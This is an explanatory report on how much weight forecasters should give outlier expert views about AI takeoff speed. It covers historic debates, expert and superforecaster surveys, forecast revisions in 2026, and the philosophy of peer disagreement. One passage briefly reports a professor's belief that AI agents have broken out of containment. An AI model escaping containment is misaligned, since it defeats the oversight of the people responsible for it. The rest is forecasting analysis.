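# How much weight forecasters should give outlier expert views on AI takeoff

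## What takeoff forecasts are and what giving weight to a view means

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. Forecasters study it separately because capable AI systems can do AI research and so help build their successors. Experts disagree about how long takeoff will last. Some expect weeks, others expect years, and some think shortages of hardware, data or ideas will stretch it to a decade or more.

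A few careful people give probabilities of a fast AI takeoff that are far from everyone else's. They may have seen something the others missed, or they may be wrong. The question is how far their views should move a forecaster's own probability, and stating it properly takes some history and a little arithmetic.

### The dispute from Good to Christiano

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 paper imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He doesn't say in the passage how long the explosion would take, and later writers have mostly argued about that.

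*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Yudkowsky debated the point with the economist Robin Hanson ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Yudkowsky argued that human brains have improved technology while staying much the same themselves, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms could use each improvement to make further ones. He thought this feedback loop would either die out or accelerate rapidly, and was unlikely to settle into a steady pace. Hanson answered that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, so a small team with a head start rarely gets far ahead of the world. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968, and had lost most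 of his funding by the early 1970s. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he understood Yudkowsky to give it more than 10%.

Ten years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a new case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which recounts Christiano's later debate with Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky doubted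 both the conclusion and the test. He argued that regulators can keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, in which case output would barely change before a fast takeoff.

### What the forecasts measure

Christiano's test measures takeoff by economic output, but others measure it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, sets Christiano's definition beside that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. If systems improve rapidly inside a laboratory that has not yet released them, a takeoff can be under way by Bostrom's definition but not by Christiano's, because economic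 output stays flat.

They also give the word "slow" very different meanings. World output doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Christiano's slow case has it doubling in four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, far above any rate recorded for the world economy. A second Astral Codex Ten essay, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson considers the label a misnomer for this reason. Progress can be gradual, with no sudden jumps, and still be fast. In this report, a fast takeoff is one that lasts months or less. Where a source uses a different cutoff, that cutoff appears with the source's figure.

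A takeoff forecast depends on the starting point as well as the end point. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's 2023 study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson gave about a 25% chance that this would take under a year, assuming that AI able to do all such tasks arrives by 2100. When Davidson instead measured from AI that could automate 20% of AI research and development to AI that could automate all of it, the chance of a takeoff under a year fell to about 10%, though Davidson's beliefs had not changed. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before the wider economy, so the measure based on the whole economy starts later, when AI is already speeding up its own development.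 If the two figures had been published under different names, a reader might well have mistaken them for a disagreement between experts.

### Arrival, speed and catastrophe

Forecasts of takeoff speed are also easy to confuse with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, but they disagreed widely about what would happen next. Sarma and colleagues note that *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very early arrival date, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that the least dangerous course might be for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) to arrive early and then improve slowly. On that view, someone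 who expects AI very soon could be less worried about catastrophe than someone who expects it late.

The three are related. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave about AI risk. It compared Yann LeCun, who is optimistic about extinction risk, with Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. So a belief about speed is only one input to a belief about catastrophe.

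Suppose, for example, that one forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if a fast takeoff happens and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%. A colleague gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, with catastrophe at 12% if it happens and 7% if it doesn't, which also comes to 9.5%. A survey that asked only about catastrophe would miss their large disagreement about takeoff.

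An outlier view is therefore a forecast on a particular question that is far from the centre of a named group of experts' forecasts, in either direction. The majority view is the central range of that group's forecasts, which need not amount to a consensus. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the growth Yudkowsky expected went far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would estimate. Yudkowsky said that numerous AI researchers believed something similar. Both statements can be true, since there can be many dissenters even when a large majority disagrees with them.

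People who expect no real takeoff can also be outliers by this definition. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which a decade or more might pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that is truly superintelligent. That position is an outlier among researchers who expect an intelligence explosion within months. A careful outlier on either side states an argument, gives explicit probabilities and answers the main objections.

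### Probability, odds and scores

Forecasters state beliefs as probabilities, but the size of a disagreement is often easier to see in odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of p is odds of p to 1 − p. Hanson's 1% is odds of 1 to 99. He attributed a probability of at least 10% to Yudkowsky, which is odds of at least 1 to 9. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio (here, the natural logarithm). They range from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero when the chances are even.

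| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 59% | 1.44 to 1 | 0.36 |

Moving from 1% to 10% and moving from 50% to 59% are both changes of nine percentage points, but the first is more than six times as large in log odds. This difference reflects how much evidence a forecaster would need to make each move. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed event is under one view than under the other. Moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, while moving from 50% to 59% takes a ratio of only 1.44. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the contributions of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

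The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

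With the 2008 numbers, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the sudden takeoff never comes, and both scores are excellent. If it does come, they score about 0.98 and 0.81, which are both very poor. Over many questions of the same kind, the 10% forecaster would beat the 1% forecaster only if such events happened more than about 5.5% of the time. But takeoff will happen once at most, and one result cannot establish a rate. The Brier score also hardly separates very low forecasts such as 1% and 0.01%, although the odds differ about a hundredfold and a planner might care a great deal which was right.

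### Three meanings of weight

Saying that an unusual view "deserves weight" can mean that forecasters should change their probabilities because of it, that someone should study it, or that people should consider it when deciding what to do.

Giving weight to someone else's probability has a fairly exact meaning. The weight is the share of the distance from your probability to theirs that you move, measured in log odds. In an example from Hanson and Yudkowsky, a reliable machine reports an 80% chance that a fair coin landed heads. A listener who began at 50% infers that the machine's evidence is worth 4 to 1, and moves to 80% as well. Now suppose the speaker is a person, and the listener suspects that the speaker overrates such evidence and that it is really worth 2 to 1. The listener then moves to 67%, which is half the distance to the speaker's view in log odds. A listener who ignored the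 speaker would stay at 50%.

A forecaster can think an idea is worth studying and still give it a low probability. In 2008, Hanson put the chance of the sudden scenario below 1%. At a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, he called it "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against" and was glad Yudkowsky was working on it. An idea can deserve research time because few people have examined it or because an answer would be valuable either way, but neither reason makes it more likely to be true.

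Decisions depend on stakes, options and costs as well as probabilities. Sarma and colleagues observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently, and give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who balance security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. They also point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable those are. A 1% chance of disaster can justify an expensive precaution, but the severity of the disaster doesn't justify forecasting 10%. A forecaster who raises the probability because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice, because they will be weighed again when the decision is made.

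The following chapters address the question about probability first, then cover study and action to show where they differ from it.

### Where the forecaster stands

Most people who need a takeoff forecast did not devise any of the competing arguments and often cannot check the technical steps, but they still have to decide how far to trust experts who contradict each other. Waiting for the experts to agree is a poor plan. Koçak and colleagues recall an earlier project in which opposing experts on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and converged little. They designed their own method for observers and policymakers, and do not promise that it will reconcile the experts.

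A third party weighing expert forecasts has to distinguish a person's own-reasoning estimate, which is the probability they reach from the arguments alone, from their all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's opinions into account. Experts seldom say which they are reporting. In 2008, Hanson wrote that he took at face value the opinion of most older AI researchers that hand-coded AI was many decades off, and he described Yudkowsky as relying on concepts worked out alone. If that account is right, Hanson's forecast of when such AI would arrive already included the researchers' view, and a third party who averaged his forecast with theirs would count their view twice.

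Sometimes the forecaster is a party to the dispute, with a worked-out position and a published number. The arithmetic stays the same, but the judgement gets harder because forecasters must also assess their own reliability. As Yudkowsky put it in the debate, a listener who discounts your argument is in effect telling you that you trust yourself too much, and each side has an obvious motive to think the other guilty of that. An analyst who starts out comparing two experts can easily become a party too, because publishing a figure means joining the argument and staking their reputation on the answer.

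## Finding out whether a view is an outlier, and among whom

Before deciding how far to move toward a forecast that seems unusual, a forecaster should check whether it is. The check needs an exact question, a named group of experts who have answered it, and the date of their answers. The forecaster can then find the middle and spread of those answers and see where the forecast falls among them. "Most experts expect AGI around mid-century" is too vague for this check because it doesn't specify which experts, what they took AGI to mean, or when they were asked. The same forecast can be at the edge of one group's answers and in the middle of another's, as several prominent forecasts were in late 2026.

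### Choosing the group

In *Is my view contrarian?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2014) considered whether he was an outlier in thinking that the long-run effect of AGI would most likely be extremely bad. A survey of the 100 most-cited authors in AI suggested that they disagreed with him. But he doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask, because he thought they knew a great deal about current methods but had usually read little about long-term effects. People who had studied those effects were the obvious alternative, but they had no standard credential and no record of predicting such things unusually well. Muehlhauser thought he was plausibly one of them and admitted that the same was true of him.

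People who specialise in a question are also seldom a fair sample of those able to judge it. Muehlhauser gave the example of religion. Nonbelievers are unlikely to spend their careers on arguments about God's existence, so most specialists are believers, and nearly all of them believed before they knew the arguments. He thought something similar might affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, since people who consider it remote tend to work on something else. One commenter on his post argued that the same applies to AI risk, where most specialists believed in the danger before they studied it, so the opinions of AI researchers outside the specialty should still count. Another called this a false analogy, because parents raise children to believe in God but not to fear AI.

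The objection has some force, but selection can happen among specialists in AI risk without any childhood teaching, if people who find a short version of the argument convincing go on to study it and the rest lose interest. People who expect AI to end in catastrophe may well decline a career building it, which could skew opinion among AI researchers too, so neither group is neutral.

Muehlhauser looked for an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts to compare his view with. If he found none, he gave up on the classification and stayed unsure how contrarian he was. A footnote includes Holden Karnofsky's useful suggestion to look for worrying patterns instead of a definition. Karnofsky worried when people who had studied a subject more than he had, and who generally thought as he did, believed he was wrong. He worried less when the disagreement came from a field with a bad track record.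 No single group has an obvious claim to expertise on takeoff, so a forecaster does better to compare a view with those of several groups and report each result.

A view can also be an outlier in one sample of a profession but not in another. Muehlhauser cites two polls, taken two years apart, that asked people attending conferences on the foundations of quantum physics when a useful quantum computer would exist. Nobody in the 2011 poll chose "50 to 100 years", but 21% did in the later one.

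### AI researchers and superforecasters

For years the usual source on AI researchers' opinions was a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 survey collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap surprised even the people who ran the survey. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

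The 2022 survey covered takeoff more directly. Respondents estimated the chance that, if machines matched people at every task, machine intelligence would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years. The median answer was 10%, so a forecaster who said 50% was far from the centre of the field at the time. These surveys are now dated, because the AI systems their respondents knew were much weaker than today's.

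The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared experts with superforecasters, who have proven records on short-range questions, and let the two groups argue. It ran from June to October 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2023). Its 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered disease, and answered dozens of shorter-range questions. They explained their forecasts, commented on one another's reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

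The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A person who says 3% is therefore typical of the AI experts, but gives about eight times the median superforecaster's probability.

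Months of debate did not close the gap, and the institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. But the two sides may not have heard each other's best case. Participants later recalled teams of mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and replies that took more than a week to arrive. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up may also have been more worried than their colleagues from the start. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

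The superforecasters' records are only a limited reason to side with them, because those records come from questions that resolve within about two years. Superforecasters also underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so waiting for those indicators to resolve will do little to show which side is right about extinction.

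### The LEAP panel

The institute's current survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Each month it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. In the first three waves, these professions gave much the same answers. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. It therefore seems to matter less than one might expect whether a forecaster consults economists or computer scientists.

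The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. This wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance, which is much harder. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

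The dates are conditional, so finding the overall probability of AGI by a given year requires multiplying two answers. For the typical expert, that probability is about 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039 and about 40% by 2050. Both figures are approximate, because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products.

The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure the typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. Experts might all give the same wide range, or they might give narrow ranges that contradict each other. To find out whether a view is an outlier, a forecaster needs to know how much the experts disagree. In an early LEAP question, the institute asked how likely AI was to help substantially in solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, and the top quarter gave at least 81%. An answer of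 30% was well below the median, but a quarter of the experts gave that or less.

### How wording can mislead

The first LEAP wave also included a question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". Many readers misunderstood this result, partly because the institute at first reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

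Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could answer 23%, so an average of such answers doesn't show how many experts think rapid progress is likely. A researcher at the institute had defended the original presentation as an appeal to the panel's collective judgement, but by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

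Critics also complained that the question had no option for people who expected less progress than the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI could already handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee. The institute's researcher replied that such people could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities. That is a reasonable defence, but choosing the nearest match makes the answers nearly useless for finding outliers. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff in 2029 and someone who expects very good AI novelists would both choose "rapid". The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

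The format of the answer can matter even more than the question's wording. In an XPT-related survey of the public, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible to this effect, but nobody knew by how much.

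Forecasts of different bad outcomes are also easy to confuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk alongside extinction, so someone can give 20% to existential catastrophe and 3% to extinction without contradiction. Loss of control is a third outcome. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans…*, reported on a survey in which nearly half the respondents had served in the US Defense Department or still did. Dozens of respondents put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or more. They may look ten times as worried as the median superforecaster on extinction, but they were answering a different question.

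### How forecasts moved in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Many forecasters responded within days. The largest published change came from the AI Futures Project, whose members were already well known for short timelines. Five authors, most of them from the group, had published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

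Their timelines had already begun to shorten. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering.) That August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

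After METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both milestones are likely to fall within about a year, the gap between them must be short, so this is a forecast of takeoff speed as well as arrival. The acceleration they inferred from METR's report surprised them, because even their most aggressive model had given it under a 4% chance less than three months earlier.

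Paul Christiano's view is striking because he had made the best-known case for gradual change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, on the current trajectory, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Patel had also changed his own view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but that he now expected it by 2030. He called this a "wild claim" and used the phrase again eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), so at least in his own estimation he was still an outlier.

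The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *'I was seriously wrong'*. In August 2025, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis spoke of something like AGI in five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to the Free Press Journal. The news site Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Legg had been giving roughly even odds by 2028 for more than a decade, so other people had moved toward his view.

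A forecaster shouldn't count each of these changes as independent evidence, because some rely on the same source. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report their biggest source of evidence, and Patel cited it too. People who have changed their minds are also more likely to publish than people who haven't. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the changes but worried that some people were going too far. He put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought much of the change was overdue, since the companies had been describing their internal pace for months.

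### Who is still an outlier

In May 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so someone who thought it more likely than not by 2030 was far from the panel's median. That view was common among people publishing new forecasts that November. The panel answered before the autumn's events and its median may well have moved since, so the May figures probably exaggerate how unusual short timelines now are among experts generally.

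Whether Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, counts as slow or fast depends on the comparison group. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil took the slower side in a discussion with Kokotajlo about the next few years. They disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research without more computing hardware, packing perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. But Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, would have been on the early side of the LEAP panel. The panel's median for AGI was ten years later, even though its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

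Fewer surveys ask about the speed of takeoff than about arrival dates. The 10% median among AI researchers in 2022 and Davidson's 25% for a takeoff under a year are rough, dated guides. Compared with those figures, Erdil's 10–20% is ordinary and Kokotajlo's estimate is an outlier. But the range of views has shifted. When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008, the believer in a sudden takeoff gave it a probability above 10%. By 2026 the sceptic was giving a similar figure, although the scenarios are not identical.

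Academic computer scientists may have changed their views as well. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. He believes that both have now happened, and complains about people who respond by choosing a new test. One professor's recollection is weaker evidence than a survey, but it is a reason to distrust old assumptions about what computer scientists think.

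The same method applies to people who expect slow progress or little danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They are clearly outliers next to Kokotajlo or Patel, but on the size of AI's impact they are close to the middle of the LEAP panel. When the institute asked panelists in the eighth wave to compare AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies, experts gave the most weight, 35%, to the level of electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, so there is no estimate of theirs to compare with other people's.

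Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has called extinction from AI less likely than an asteroid strike, and lists of experts' estimates usually put his at under 0.01%. The table compares that figure with the XPT medians and with 90%.

| Chance that AI causes extinction | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (upper end of LeCun's range) | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 1 to 262 | −5.57 |
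| 3% (XPT AI experts) | 1 to 32 | −3.48 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |

In log odds, LeCun and someone who says 90% are about equally far from the experts' median, although LeCun looks much closer in percentage points. A forecaster who asks for unusually good reasons from the person at 90% should therefore ask the same of LeCun. But nobody should put much weight on the gap between 0.01% and 0.38%, because the public's estimates of tiny probabilities differed 750,000-fold depending on the form of the answer. Asking LeCun for the chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030 would be more informative, because those probabilities are likely to be large enough for people to tell apart.

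## The case for moving toward those who disagree

A forecaster who knows that a forecast is an outlier still has to decide what to do about it. Some philosophers defend a conciliatory response, in which people should usually move toward those who disagree with them. Others defend a steadfast response, in which people may often keep the view they reached by assessing the evidence themselves. The conciliatory argument starts from everyday cases that hardly anyone disputes, but it is harder to say how much of it holds for takeoff, where nobody can look up the answer.

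### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total equally. One works out the shares mentally and gets $43, while another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels unusually sure tonight. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

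The two diners are peers, meaning that each is about as well informed as the other and as likely to be right. The first diner can cite the sum that came to $43 as evidence that the friend slipped, and the friend can cite their own sum in the same way. Christensen asks what the diners would have said beforehand about who would be wrong if they disagreed. Each would have given even odds, knowing that they would find their own calculation convincing, so finding it convincing now shouldn't change those odds. Similarly, if two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, the person wearing the first has no reason to trust it more than the second.

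In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen calls the underlying principle Independence. When people judge how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, they should set aside their own reasoning about that question. They may still consider the other person's record, training, sobriety and access to evidence. The full argument runs as follows:

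1. Two people study the same evidence and reach different answers, so at least one of them has probably made a mistake.
2. Judging by everything except the disputed reasoning, each is equally likely to have made it.
3. Under Independence, neither may use the disputed reasoning to break the tie.
4. Each should therefore treat the other's answer as about as likely to be right as their own, and adjust their probability to match.

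*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) named this the equal weight view. In the version quoted by the philosopher Alastair Wilson, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have assigned before thinking the question through, given what you have since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Those circumstances include a peer's evident exhaustion but not the peer's failure to reach your answer. Elga argued that rejecting the view leads to an absurd result, because you could then go through a long list of disagreements with a peer and conclude, without checking any answers, that the peer had made most of the mistakes.

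Suppose two peers have studied the same evidence about takeoff, and one gives a 90% chance that it will last less than a year while the other gives 10%. On the equal weight view, both should move to about 50%. A bystander who knows only the two numbers and that the experts are peers should also settle on about 50%. If both experts stay put, one will get a Brier score of 0.01 and the other 0.81, for an average of 0.41. If both move to 50%, each will score 0.25 whatever happens. The expert who turns out to be right would have scored better by staying put, but neither can tell in advance which of them that will be.

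The 50% reflects doubt about who made the mistake, and doesn't mean that the evidence is balanced. A bystander able to assess the evidence might reasonably reach a different probability, and defenders of "total evidence" and "right reasons" views take this point much further. Equal weight also doesn't always mean splitting the difference. In an example from Christensen's 2011 paper, someone who is 92% sure learns that a peer independently reached 91%. The first person should become more confident, because the peer's answer suggests that they didn't make a mistake.

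The argument also applies when the people who disagree are not equally reliable. Christensen describes a doctor who gives one of two diagnoses a 65% chance, while a slightly more reliable colleague gives it 35%. The doctor should end up a little below 50% and treat the patient accordingly. If the colleague were slightly less reliable, the doctor should still move substantially toward 35%.

### One dissenter among many

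Christensen also imagines a person with ordinary arithmetic skills who calculates a $43 share of a restaurant bill, while 17 arithmetic whizzes at the table all get $45. He argues that sticking to $43 with undiminished confidence would be grossly irrational, even if $43 turned out to be correct. Similarly, if someone's unusual view about AI turned out to be right, that wouldn't show that they had been reasonable to ignore everyone else.

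Suppose ten peers estimate the probability of a fast takeoff, and nine say 10% while one says 90%. If each forecast counts equally, the average is 18%, or about 15% if they average log odds. In log odds, the dissenter must move nine-tenths of the way to the others, while they move only one-tenth of the way to the dissenter. Likewise, a lone sceptic at 10% among nine people at 90% ends up at 82% with a simple average. In a group of 300, a single expert at 90% raises an average of 10% to only about 10.3%.

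Forecasters can give a dissenter more weight if they have some reason to consider that person better than a peer. If the person at 90% deserved as much weight as three of the others, the average would rise from 18% to 30%. Under Independence, the reason would have to be something like a better record on earlier questions or access to unreleased AI systems. It can't be that the dissenter's argument for a fast takeoff seems convincing, if the experts are disputing that argument.

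Counting heads also means assuming that each person judged separately. The 17 diners' agreement is much stronger evidence than one calculation if they each did the sum themselves, but hardly stronger if 16 of them copied the answer from the first one's napkin. The calculation for statistically dependent experts comes later.

### Lewis's argument for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) is the most thorough application of these ideas to everyday belief. Gregory Lewis argues that people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer. People already do something similar when they see all their neighbours' bins out and conclude that they had the wrong day.

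In his main example, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, put the probability that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so he says 60%. Over ten thousand such trees, Oliver will make smaller errors than he would by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver does about their reliability, so they should say 60% as well.

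Lewis argues that averaging the two numbers doesn't throw away what Adam knows about leaves, because Adam's 80% already reflects it. If Adam then adjusts the average upward because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

The benefit grows with more people because individual errors partly cancel. If guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers. With ten guessers it is about a third of one person's typical error, and with a hundred it is a tenth. But AI forecasts fit this description poorly, because superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated recent progress, and averaging can't remove a shared error.

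Lewis thinks that when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it, but not so much that they adopt the contrarian's view. He compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. The comparison is based on his impression of the people he has watched, and he offers no count of their successes and failures.

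His test for contrarians who believe they have found something the experts missed is to publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. By that standard, Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff did badly for a long time. It had been public since 2008, and in 2022 the median AI researcher still thought a rapid takeoff unlikely. But the test works only if experts examine the argument, and many of the researchers had probably never read it. Forecasters also can't apply the test to what people inside AI companies learn from systems they aren't allowed to discuss.

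If everyone deferred to everyone else, nobody would discover anything. Lewis's solution is for people to keep one estimate based on their own reasoning, which he calls a credence "by my lights", and an all-things-considered estimate that also gives weight to other people's views. He gives the example of the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for unorthodox views on macroeconomics but says that, if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour. An AI researcher could likewise spend a career developing the case for a fast takeoff and report a 90% chance of one by their own lights, but make plans based on an all-things-considered estimate of 25%.

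### Whether the view defeats itself

Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject views as conciliatory as his. Someone who holds such a view and applies it consistently should apparently give it up. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* considers the reply that critics of the equal weight view, however talented, must have a blind spot here, since good arguments for it don't move them. But a supporter of Independence can hardly say that, because the two sides disagree about how good those arguments are. In a 2007 footnote, Christensen accepted that he ought to become less confident in his paper if half his philosophical peers read it carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think they had missed something.

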